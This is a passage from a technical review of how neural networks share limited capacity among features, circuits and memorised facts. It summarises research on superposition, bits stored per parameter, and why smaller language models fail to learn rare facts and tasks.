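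The evidence is indirect, however. The measured number of features depends on how well the autoencoder recovers them, and an autoencoder can split one feature into several. Adversarial training also changes which features are useful, so a falling count might reflect a change in the task as well as a lack of room. Bereska and colleagues tested fairly small image classifiers, so it remains unclear where large language models fall between abundance and scarcity.

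Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for signs of interference in language models. Dividing the overlap bound by the number of pairs shows that, when features greatly outnumber the m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least about 1/m. If a model represents all its features and its errors come from these overlaps, its loss should fall as 1/m. The loss in their toy model fell this way for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the toy model dropped its rarer features instead, the loss depended on how often the missing features occurred.

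Weight decay controlled how much the features shared dimensions. With strong weight decay, the layer stored only about as many features as it had dimensions. When a rule that pushed each feature's vector towards length 1 replaced weight decay, the models stored nearly all the features and had a lower loss at the same width. So width alone does not determine how many features a layer stores, and a feature may be missing because weight decay shrank its weights.

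Liu and colleagues tested real models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α, where m is the model's width, and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. With an α of 0.91, doubling the width cuts the width-dependent term by about 47%, compared with 50% for an α of exactly 1.

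The match with the predicted exponent suggests but does not establish that interference causes the loss. Liu and colleagues treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as one feature, and measured overlaps only in the final matrix, which converts activations into scores for the next token. Features in earlier layers could behave differently. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. Other mechanisms predict the same exponent. Liu and colleagues mention a model with no shortage of dimensions, in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise and a larger network averages more of the noise away. A stronger test would change the amount of overlap in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed.

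If interference does explain the fit, dimensions have a positive shadow price in all of these models, though one that shrinks as they grow.

### Equal shares and unequal harm

Once the capacity shares add up to the width of the layer, one feature can gain capacity only if another loses it, but the harm from sharing can still vary. In the earlier example, two features in one dimension are each present in 10% of inputs. The table gives the expected total error for the three arrangements described above as the two features occur together more or less often.

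| Inputs that contain both features | Opposite directions | Same direction | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1%, as for independent features | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10%, so they always occur together | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each feature has a share of ½ in both arrangements that keep the two features, but the lowest error in each row goes from 0 to 0.02 to 0.05 and back to 0. A second dimension would remove all of this error. Features that never appear together can share a dimension without error, and so can features that always appear together, because one number is enough to describe both. Sharing causes error in between, when the features appear together often enough to interfere but not so regularly that one can stand for the other.

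The trained networks of Elhage and colleagues followed much the same pattern. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, while those that usually did got separate dimensions if there was room and nearby directions if there wasn't. When there was even less room, training merged them into one feature. Some overlap may also be useful in itself. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that overlap because they rarely occur together from features that overlap because they are related, such as the days of the week, whose arrangement can encode their order. Related features might still overlap in a layer with enough dimensions to separate them.

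When a layer represents many features, the harm from sharing dimensions depends on how many features are active in each input. In the wide layers that Guo and colleagues studied, the total loss grew roughly with the square of the number of active features, so the error per active feature grew roughly in proportion to the number active alongside it. Doubling that number raises this error about as much as halving the layer's width, while adding features that are almost never active raises it little.

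Features therefore compete for dimensions only when they are active on the same inputs and the resulting errors affect the loss. A circuit that closes Python strings and one that helps to rhyme French verse could store their features along the same dimensions with almost no effect on the loss. Separate dimensions are more useful for two circuits that track different properties of the same sentence.

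## How many computations and facts fit in the weights

If the number of features active at once stays fixed, the width a layer needs to store features grows only with the logarithm of their total number, so doubling the width roughly squares the number of features it can store. But a network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, and its weights have to specify which inputs lead to which outputs. These specifications take up space in the weights even when the features are inactive.

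A network's capacity for computing therefore differs from its capacity for storing, and both differ from the number of facts it can recall. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call capacity, each measuring a different resource.

### Counting the functions a network can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first limits on how much a network can compute with overlapping features. In the paper's main task, the network receives many yes-or-no inputs, and each of its N outputs indicates whether both inputs in a particular pair are present. One neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A network with a separate neuron for each pair therefore needs N neurons.

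If only two inputs are active at a time, far fewer neurons are enough. Adler and Shavit designed a network with a fixed number of layers whose width grows as √N·log N for N outputs, or about 14,000 neurons for a million outputs, before constant factors. Their basic method assigns each output a random set of neurons, called a channel, and sends both of that output's inputs to it. Subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU leaves the channel active only if both inputs are present. Because channels overlap, one active pair also produces weak activity in other channels. Later steps average over each channel and remove whatever falls below a threshold.

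The averaging works only while the noise stays small. In a simpler task, a network of width m copies N inputs to its outputs in a new order, and the noise in each neuron grows as N·log²N/m². Here m² is the number of weights in one layer. All N copying instructions overlap in those weights, so adding more makes each one harder to read.

We can show by counting that a better design could not do much more. Suppose a network has three outputs, and we want to be able to choose their order. Each of the 3! = 6 orders is a different function. The architecture is the same for all six, so each function needs its own setting of the parameters. Six settings take at least 3 bits, since 2 bits have only four settings.

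N outputs can be arranged in N! orders, so specifying one takes log₂(N!) bits, or roughly N·log₂N. A network of width m with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight stores a total number of bits proportional to m². N can therefore be at most on the order of m²/log m.

For example, three 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrices with 8 bits per weight contain 24 million bits. By this argument, such a network can compute at most about 1.3 million ordered outputs. Doubling the width raises this limit by a factor of about 3.5, to about 4.6 million, but squares the number of features that a layer can represent.

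The argument still works if the network makes mistakes on some inputs. Adler and Shavit choose a large set of functions that differ on many inputs, so even an imperfect network's outputs are enough to identify which one it is computing. Error-correcting codes use the same idea to recover garbled messages. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the proven minimum for networks that may make mistakes falls from about N·log N bits to a number proportional to N.

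The limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any function in the family, given the right weights, and not to any single function. For example, copying a million inputs in reverse order is one of the N! possible tasks, but a short rule describes it completely. Almost all the other orders have no such rule. A trained language model computes one particular function, and the theorem does not establish whether that function is one of the few with a short description.

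Adler and Shavit answer that an architecture has to be able to learn many different functions before training settles on one. They sketch how to extend the result to language models by shuffling the words of a training text. The parameters would need on the order of r·log r bits if every sufficiently different shuffle of r words led to a different trained model, which they do not prove.

For circuits, this means the ceiling applies to unrelated computations. Two circuits that follow a common rule can share one copy of it, which counts only once toward the ceiling.

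### Fitting whole circuits into shared neurons

A pairwise AND takes a single neuron, but most circuits have several neurons in each of several layers. A construction called circuits in superposition extends the analysis to these larger circuits. It packs T small circuits, each d neurons wide and L layers deep, into one network that is D neurons wide and also has L layers. At most z of the circuits are active on any one input. If each circuit had its own neurons, D/d of them would fit.

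The construction instead copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network and averages the copies to read its value. With S copies, any two circuits overlap in at most one of them, so another circuit can add at most 1/S of its own value to the average. The assignment of circuits to neurons changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep overlapping.

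In the first layer, the active circuits leak into the inactive ones. The leakage has a typical size of √(zd/D) relative to the signal, leaving out constant factors. This depends on how many circuits are active and not on how many exist, just as with stored features. In the second layer, however, the weights of all T circuits act on the leaked signal. An inactive circuit has no activations, but its weights are still there. They pass some of the leakage back to the active circuits as noise of typical size

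√(zTd²/D²),

which grows with the total number of circuits. This is why adding an inactive computation has a cost when adding an inactive feature has almost none.

The construction also needs inactive circuits to filter out small disturbances, for example with a negative bias that keeps their neurons at zero. Otherwise, the noise would grow at every layer until it overwhelmed the signal.

Keeping the typical noise small limits T to about D²/(zd²). Keeping even the worst noise small, for every circuit on every input, limits it to about

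T ≈ D²/(z²d²),

up to logarithmic factors. The table applies this second limit to a network 10,000 neurons wide with circuits 10 neurons wide.

| Circuits active at once (z) | Circuits that fit side by side | Circuits that fit with shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 32 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

The shared limit is D/(z²d) times the D/d circuits that fit side by side, so sharing fits in more circuits only when z²d is less than D. Wider circuits lose this advantage with fewer active at once. If D is 10,000 and d is 100, only 100 circuits fit side by side, and sharing stops helping once 10 are active at once.

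The true break-even point probably comes earlier, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms, and because circuits with their own neurons have no noise. With 10,000 circuits and 10 active at once, the typical noise in the second layer is about 0.32 of the signal. Cutting the noise to 0.1 of the signal means reducing the number of circuits to 1,000, and that many could each have their own neurons anyway. The large gains come when very few circuits are active at once.

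When exactly one circuit is active, a different construction removes the noise completely. It divides the network's neurons into blocks of size d and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks. The input specifies which pair to use. The circuit's activations start in the first block and alternate between the two with each layer. At each step, a large negative bias switches off all the other blocks.

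If each circuit is 8 neurons wide, 1,024 neurons divide into 128 blocks, which form 128² = 16,384 ordered pairs. A test with randomly chosen circuits confirmed that 16,384 circuits, one per pair, fit in a network 1,280 neurons wide, where the extra 256 neurons hold the labels for the two blocks. Only 160 such circuits would fit side by side at that width. The test covered a single layer, but further layers can repeat the step because the output has the same format as the input.

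In this design, each neuron takes part in 255 circuits, but no two circuits compute with the same weights. Connecting one block of 8 neurons to another takes 8 × 8 = 64 weights, so the 16,384 circuits together use 1,048,576 weights, which is every weight in the 1,024 × 1,024 matrix.

Lucius Bushnaq, who helped develop the theory of circuits in superposition, concludes that there is no superposition in parameter space. Although a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, a network cannot perform more independent operations than it has parameters, because each operation takes some bits to specify. Circuits can still share a weight whose value suits all of them, but then they are not fully independent, and describing them together takes fewer bits than describing each one separately.

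Bushnaq also conjectured that if the circuits don't interact and the network has enough parameters for all of them, training one large network on T tasks might be much like T separate training runs, without the tasks competing for parameters. On this view, circuits can share neurons without competing, and they begin to compete for weights when their combined description approaches the size of the network.

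Circuits that share neurons can still suppress each other while they run. *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection* (Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar, 2026) models a brain-like network whose weight matrix is the sum of many small matrices, one for each task. With two tasks, activity for the weaker one started normally, then faded to zero as activity for the stronger one grew. Neurons in the model respond less to additional input when they are already strongly active, so activity for one task weakens the response to the other. The suppression remains even in the limit of infinitely many neurons, so a lack of room does not explain it.

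Capacity did matter when there were many tasks relative to the number of neurons. The strongest task no longer dominated, and the network's activity fluctuated irregularly without settling on any task. Slightly strengthening one task's connections was enough to make that task dominate. Marschall and colleagues did not train their network, and they gave the tasks no common parts, so their results show what can happen when unrelated circuits share neurons and nothing in the input selects between them.

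### Whether training finds shared solutions

All these constructions use hand-designed weights. Gradient descent might never find anything like them, in which case circuits in trained networks could compete for neurons they could in principle have shared. Researchers have tested this with a small model and have changed their conclusion twice.

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. The obvious solution is to use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the rest. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring one gives an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation.

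Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the gain. The original network had a connection that carried the inputs around the neurons and added them to the output. The inputs overlapped slightly along this path, so the neurons had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x), where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. The network reduced its loss by fitting this accidental mixture.

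When Bhagat and colleagues varied M, the advantage over the obvious solution grew with the size of M, up to a point, and disappeared when M was zero. When they took a network trained with M and continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. This rules out the possibility that M only helps training find a shared solution that would survive without it.

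Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixture and instead changed the loss from the squared error to the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily. (Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers.) If a network can either compute one output perfectly and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8, the squared errors add up to 1 and 1.28, respectively, so dropping an output is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so computing both imperfectly is better.

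With squared error, the network again learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the others. With fourth-power error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its fourth-power error was about 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. Every tested exponent above 2, starting with 2.5, gave a shared solution.

The shared solution resembles the hand-designed ones. Each function uses its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. To test whether these combinations identify the functions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one function's input and placed them on a second function's neurons. In every case, the second function's output was the strongest. They also built networks from artificial combinations with small overlaps, using three adjustable numbers, and the best had a loss only 12% higher than the trained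 network's.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can find shared solutions, at least in a small network. It also shows that the effect of a neuron shortage can depend on the loss function. With squared error, 50 functions each get a neuron and the other 50 get none, which is close to circuits competing until some lose. When the loss uses the fourth power of the error instead, the network computes all 100 functions, each slightly less accurately. The shared network's outputs are systematically too small, because shrinking them also reduces the leakage into the many inactive outputs.

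Language models minimise cross-entropy instead of either of these losses. Cross-entropy depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so the toy results don't show which outcome to expect in a language model. The toy network also has only one layer of neurons, and the noise that limits circuits in superposition first appears in the second layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ask whether the shared solution would still arise with several layers.

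Shared solutions can also differ from the theoretical ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a toy network on a version of the pairwise AND task and found a dense circuit, whereas the theory had proposed sparse circuits, in which each output uses only a few neurons. If circuits in large models are dense too, researchers who look for a small set of connections will miss part of each circuit and could mistake two overlapping circuits for one.

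### How many bits a parameter holds

Facts are easier to count than circuits because each fact carries a known amount of information. If a person is equally likely to have been born in any of 200 cities, their birthplace carries log₂200, or about 7.6, bits. Researchers can generate random facts, train a model on them and calculate from its answers how many bits it must have stored.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used biographies of invented people to measure how many facts a model can store. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. The first five together carry about 47 bits per person, given the number of possible values for each. The place of work adds almost nothing because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so the model has to learn it only once per employer.

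Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a biography takes up about 23 parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each lost none of the facts, but compressing them to 4 bits each reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

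The models stored much less when their training data mixed the facts with other text. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text was "junk" with no useful knowledge, and the model saw each useful fact 100 times. It stored one twentieth as many useful bits as it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3, so the model had not yet learned most of the missing facts at 100 exposures, rather than having run out of room for them. Adding a marker to the start of every useful text also reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to 2, with no extra parameters.

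Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity more directly by training models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits and each sequence 704, with no pattern that could help a model predict it. The number of bits a model memorises from a sequence is 704 minus the number of bits still needed to encode it with the model. Adding these up over all the sequences gives the model's total memorisation.

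The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount they memorised rose to a plateau of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 whole sequences of 704 bits each. If a model of this size trains on a million sequences and reaches the plateau, it can store an average of only 25 bits per sequence.

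This is the clearest case of a contested resource so far. The capacity is finite, the model would have a lower loss with more of it, and every bit used to store one sequence is unavailable for another. It is also an extreme case, because random sequences share nothing that a model could store once and reuse.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary text, where sequences have a lot in common. The models again memorised individual sequences until the data exceeded their capacity. After that, they memorised less about each text and became better at predicting new ones. One explanation the researchers mention is that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them. If that is right, limited capacity can lead a model to replace many specific memories with general circuits, rather than replace one memory with another.

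The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter varies with the setup. It averaged 3.5 for 16-bit weights and 3.8 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision adds little. With the same kind of random data, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained only about 0.78 bits per parameter for its own family of small transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two better-known results into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

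All these figures are also lower limits, because a longer or better training run might store more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. For several models, the adapters measured zero bits on the largest dataset, although tests with smaller datasets showed that the same adapters could store more. Within the 16,000 training steps, they had learned the overall statistics of the random tokens but had not memorised any sequence well enough to count. A model can therefore look full, or unable to store anything, when it has had too much to learn in the time available.

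### Facts that a model leaves out

In practice, facts are a small part of what a language model learns, and they share its parameters with everything else. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the size of the model and the fraction of biographies.

Recall had sharp thresholds in both model size and the fraction of the training text made up of biographies. When the fraction was fixed, small models recalled almost none of the biographies, while models above a certain size recalled most of them. When the size was fixed, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing with biographies at 30% of the training text, but about 80% of the facts at 40%. A 70-million-parameter model, which trained on fewer biographies, began to improve only above 30%.

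When biographies made up 20% of the training text, the smaller model recalled almost nothing from them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each one. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 1,000 exposures were enough to reach full capacity when there was no other text.

The models had plenty of room for the biographies alone. If the attributes carry about 47 bits per person, as in the earlier experiments, the 1.28 million biographies given to the larger model contain about 60 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 820 million bits. The biographies would have used about 7% of its capacity, but the model did not learn them.

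Gu and colleagues explain this with the marginal value of capacity, which also determined how two circuits should divide a resource in the earlier example. Web text has a few very common patterns and many rarer ones, so the first units of capacity given to it are worth a lot and later ones less and less. The biographies are all equally frequent, so each unit is worth the same until the model has learned them all.

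Suppose that giving web text *a* units of capacity leaves a loss of 100/*a*, so that one more unit lowers the loss by about 100/*a*². Suppose also that each unit given to the biographies lowers the total loss by 0.01, and that 50 units are enough for all of them. An extra unit then lowers the loss more if it goes to web text, until *a* reaches 100. A model with 100 units therefore learns no biographies, although it has twice the capacity they need. A model with 125 units learns half of them, and one with 150 learns them all. If the biographies were twice as frequent, each unit given to them would lower the loss by 0.02, and the model would start to learn them at about 71 units.

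This is competition for capacity in the full sense. The network fails to learn the biographies because its parameters are better used on the web text, and it would learn them if it were larger. The competition is also one-sided, since no capacity shifts away from the web text until the biographies are worth learning.

Gu and colleagues tested a surprising implication of the theory, that a model can learn more facts from fewer biographies. If the biographies fill a fixed share of the training text, removing some makes each of the others more frequent, and so more valuable to learn. In one setting, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies. With only a quarter of the set, it recalled 23.5% of the facts in the full set, nearly everything it had seen. With 56%, it recalled about 40%, the equivalent of half a million biographies. With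 62.5%, recall fell back to almost zero.

The same model could therefore hold at least half a million biographies, and whether it learned them depended on how often each one appeared. This is strong evidence against the simple idea that a network fills up and has no room for the last facts in training.

It is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from an optimal division of capacity and how much from slow learning. The theory predicts that a model that has reached the lowest loss its capacity allows would never learn facts below the threshold. In experiments with the 70-million-parameter model, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy rose faster than exponentially as the biographies became a smaller part of the text. With very long training, the model might still have learned some of the biographies. The runs with 3,000 exposures make it unlikely that the model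 simply saw the facts too few times, but they don't rule out that web text slows the learning of rare facts without using up the capacity to store them.

Thresholds also appear when models learn simple calculations. Gu and colleagues also mixed web text with mathematical text that included worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. The models went abruptly from failing at this task to doing it well as either model size or the fraction of mathematical text increased. A model can apparently leave out a circuit for a small calculation just as it can leave out a list of birth dates, even though the circuit needs far less information than a long list.

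The theory also predicts how frequent a fact must be for a model to learn it. If the loss on web text falls as 1/M^α with model size M, the threshold frequency should fall as 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The exponent they measured for biographies was 1.152. At that exponent, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts about 2.2 times rarer.

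Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three families of published models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, using questions about real people and things. Nobody outside the developers knows how often each fact occurred in the training data, so they used visits to the relevant Wikipedia page as a substitute. Larger models answered questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity threshold fell roughly as a power of the model's size, at a rate that differed between families.

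## Common and rare tasks that share one network

The models in Gu and colleagues' experiments may have left out rare facts because their capacity was better used elsewhere, or because web text slowed the learning of those facts. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies this competition for capacity in a network simple enough to calculate the best use of its capacity exactly, then looks for the same effects in language models.

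### Which features a shared encoder keeps

The toy network has to perform up to 32 tasks. Its input is a list of 1,024 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Each task is to estimate the values of several features, which are fixed weighted combinations of these numbers, and no two tasks use the same feature. A shared encoder compresses the input into N numbers, where N is the encoder's width. Each task has its own decoder, which estimates that task's feature values from the N numbers using only weighted sums. A label on each input selects the right decoder, so the tasks can compete only for the encoder's N dimensions.

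Suppose a task makes up a fraction π of the training data, and one of its features has strength λ, meaning that leaving the feature out of the encoder adds λ to the average squared error on that task. Leaving it out then adds πλ to the loss averaged over all the data. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. They prove that the best encoder keeps the N features with the highest utility, and that its loss is the sum of the utilities of the others.

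A feature of strength 2 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has the same utility, 0.02, as a feature of strength 0.5 in a task that makes up 4%. Rare tasks are therefore at a disadvantage, and so are complex ones, whose answers depend on many weak features instead of a few strong ones.

Suppose the common tasks have five features, with utilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and a rare task has one feature with a utility of 0.02.

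| Width | Utilities of the features kept | Remaining loss | Fall in loss from one more dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 (rare) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 6 | all six | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the marginal value of a dimension. The network represents the rare feature only at width 5 and above, and at width 5 that feature displaces the weakest common one. Up to width 4, sharing harms only the rare task, which could have had its own dimension in a separate network. At width 5, sharing instead harms the common tasks, which would otherwise have used the fifth dimension for their weakest feature. At width 6, sharing harms neither.

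Making a rare task more frequent in training can have the same effect as widening the network. If the rare task appeared three times as often and the other utilities stayed the same, its feature would have a utility of 0.06, and the network would keep it at width 4 and above. Gu and colleagues used a similar idea to help models learn more biographies. They added more compact versions of the facts to the training text, so that each fact occurred more often in the same amount of text.

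When Huang and colleagues trained such networks, the losses closely matched the rule. In the simplest version, each task had a single feature, all of equal strength, so the rule predicted that a network would need a width of 10 to learn the tenth most common task. The trained networks matched this prediction as closely as could be checked with the widths tested. When the tasks differed in complexity, the networks sometimes learned a strong feature of a rare task before the weaker features of a common one, as the utilities predict.

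The main runs lasted 100,000 steps. Huang and colleagues extended them to a million steps at six widths, and the tasks that had not been learned by step 100,000 were still unlearned. In this network, at least, longer training doesn't lead to learning a task that lacks utility.

### How common tasks undo a rare feature

The rule describes the best encoder but not how training reaches it. Some of the tasks that the wider networks learned made up only 0.25% of the data, and training on the rest of the data changed the same weights.

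A common task changes the encoder less as the network learns it. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most

2√(μ₁δ),

where μ₁ is the highest utility of any common feature and δ is the total utility of the common features still missing from the encoder. In the example, μ₁ is 0.5. An encoder with the three strongest common features is missing 0.06, so the gradient is at most 0.35. With four the limit is 0.14, and with all five it is zero. Something similar happened in the three-neuron network, where both output weights stopped changing once the answer was right.

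This limit on the gradient doesn't fully explain why narrow networks lose rare features. An encoder of width 4 that has settled on the four strongest common features also receives no average gradient from the common tasks, because no small change would lower their loss. Narrow and wide networks differ when a rare example disturbs the encoder.

Suppose a batch of rare examples turns one of the encoder's directions away from a common feature of utility μ and towards a rare feature of utility u, through an angle θ. The overall loss then changes by

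(μ − u) sin²θ.

At width 4, the weakest feature kept has a utility of 0.05, so the turn raises the loss by 0.03 sin²θ and further training reverses it. At width 5, training on the common tasks alone would also keep the feature with utility 0.01, so the turn lowers the loss by 0.01 sin²θ and training completes it. The critical width for a rare feature is therefore the smallest width at which the weakest common feature in the encoder has no more utility than the rare one. A still wider encoder has some directions that hold no common feature, and a rare feature can form there without the common tasks reversing it.

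If an encoder has one dimension for two tasks, and that dimension points almost entirely at the common feature, this pull shrinks its small remaining angle towards the rare feature. Each training step on the common task multiplies the angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.01, about 82% of the angle is left after 10 such steps and 13% after 100. Huang and colleagues also simulated one and two neurons with a common task in 90% of examples and a rare one in 10%. The common task took over the single neuron, while the two neurons each came to specialise in one task.

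### Learning and losing the same task

If common tasks gradually erase what a network has learned about a rare one, the time between rare examples should matter even when their total number doesn't change. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for a fixed interval of between 64 and 1,280 steps, then put enough of its examples into one batch to restore its long-run frequency of about 6 in 10,000. After the longest interval, nearly 400 of the 512 examples in the batch came from the rare task.

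They measured how much of the rare task's features the encoder captured, on a scale where 0 is what a random encoder would capture and 1 is everything. In narrow networks the measure rose after each injection and fell almost to zero before the next, so the network relearned the task nearly from scratch each time. Wider networks kept some of what they had learned, so each injection could build on the last. Longer gaps between injections lowered the measure at every width, but the drop was much steeper in narrow networks. The common tasks were largely unaffected.

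The utility rule predicts the same outcome for every gap because the frequency is the same, so the differences between gaps must come from the course of training. A network can therefore do worse on a rare task, with no change in its capacity, because the examples arrive in widely spaced bursts. Training on tasks strictly one after another is the extreme case.

### Invented tasks in a language model

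Huang and colleagues next trained OLMo, an open language model, from scratch in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted a task into this text that the models were unlikely to meet anywhere else. They chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example was two of these tokens followed by one of two label tokens, which showed whether the first token's number was smaller than the second's. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs went into training and the rest into a test set. A model that does well on the unseen pairs must have learned something about the order of the tokens, not just memorised the training pairs.

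The team varied how often the task appeared, from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned it at lower frequencies than smaller ones and did better on the unseen pairs. A second invented task, adding the hidden numbers modulo 100, gave the same pattern.

Larger models learn most things faster, so this result could reflect speed alone. Comparing each model's loss on the comparison task with its loss on ordinary text is more informative. When each batch contained between 10 and 100 examples of the task, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so two models with equal loss on ordinary text had about equal loss on the task. At one example per batch, the smaller models left this curve one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off. If they had only been slower at everything, they would have stayed on the curve.

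The task itself requires very little capacity. In a large model that had learned it well, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer that represented the order of the tokens. When they replaced its value for one input with its value for another, the model's answer changed as predicted 96% of the time. Specifying an order for 100 tokens takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. The smallest model has about 7 million parameters and could store around 14 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, so a shortage of total storage can't explain why small models failed to learn the task. As with the biographies, the explanation has to involve what else the same weights could be doing, or how other text disturbs them.

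Longer gaps between examples of the task also raised the loss in the language models. One example in every batch gave a lower loss than 100 examples in every hundredth batch, although the total number of examples was the same.

### Gradients from unrelated text

Huang and colleagues looked for this disturbance directly by comparing gradients. They chose the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task and computed the gradient of the task's loss, over all 10,000 pairs, with respect to those neurons' weights. Using this gradient as a reference direction, they measured its cosine similarity with the gradients from ordinary training batches. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, like the overlap between two feature directions.

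In the 20-million-parameter model, gradients from text unrelated to the task had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the task direction. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average similarity was within 0.0001 of zero, with a spread of 0.02. On batches that did contain the task, the larger model's full gradient had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 with the task direction. The similarity in the smaller model varied widely from batch to batch. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent signal in the smaller model came from accidental overlap with other text.

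The average similarity of 0.10 is positive, which means that a small step on unrelated text would, on average, slightly reduce the task's loss. Overwriting requires steps in the opposite direction, so the average alone is not evidence of harm. The wide spread is better evidence of interference between tasks, because it means unrelated batches keep moving the task's weights by varying amounts.

Geometry could explain much of the difference in spread. Two random directions overlap less when they have more components, and each first-layer neuron has 192 inputs in the 20-million-parameter model but 2,048 in the larger one. For the same number of neurons, purely random gradients would have typical similarities about 3.3 times as large in the smaller model, and the measured spread was about 4.5 times as large. This is consistent with extra width reducing interference, but it could arise even if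 no neurons in the larger model are dedicated to the rare task.

### What the toy encoder excludes

The theory keeps the encoder's directions at right angles, which excludes superposition, so an encoder with N dimensions holds exactly N features. In the experiments, training could make the directions overlap, but this would not have helped, because the decoders are linear and every input contains some amount of every feature, including those of tasks that the input isn't testing. Under these conditions, the earlier capacity rule also gives each feature either a whole dimension or none, since a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

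Language is different because most features are absent from most text. When Liu and colleagues allowed strong superposition in their toy model, almost none of the loss came from unlearned features. In such a network, crowding would make many features slightly noisier instead of removing the rarest ones, and the network could still represent a rare feature even if it were much narrower than the critical width that Huang and colleagues calculate.

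The small OLMo models failed to learn rare tasks even though they could use superposition. This makes it plausible that something like the utility rule applies to real networks, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. Shi and colleagues suggest changing a network's width or the statistics of its features and checking whether interference predicts the change in loss. The OLMo experiments changed the width and the frequency of a task, but Huang and colleagues measured overlap between gradients rather than between features. The gradient results also cover only one task, in one layer of three models.

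Huang and colleagues offer their account as a partial explanation of why larger models learn more. Larger networks can also represent more functions and learn more from each example. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters, but Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for biographies in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion.

### Tasks with features in common

Tasks in the toy network have no features in common, so one task can displace another or leave it alone, but never help it. If tasks could share features, the formula for the loss would stay the same, and a shared feature's utilities would add up. Suppose the rare feature with a utility of 0.02 also has a utility of 0.04 for a common task. Its total utility is then 0.06, so the network keeps it at width 4 and above, whereas with the rare task alone it would need a width of at least 5.

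Languages are the best-measured example of tasks that both compete for capacity and help each other. A model can use the same knowledge of geography or arithmetic in French and in Swahili, but it needs separate knowledge of each language's words.

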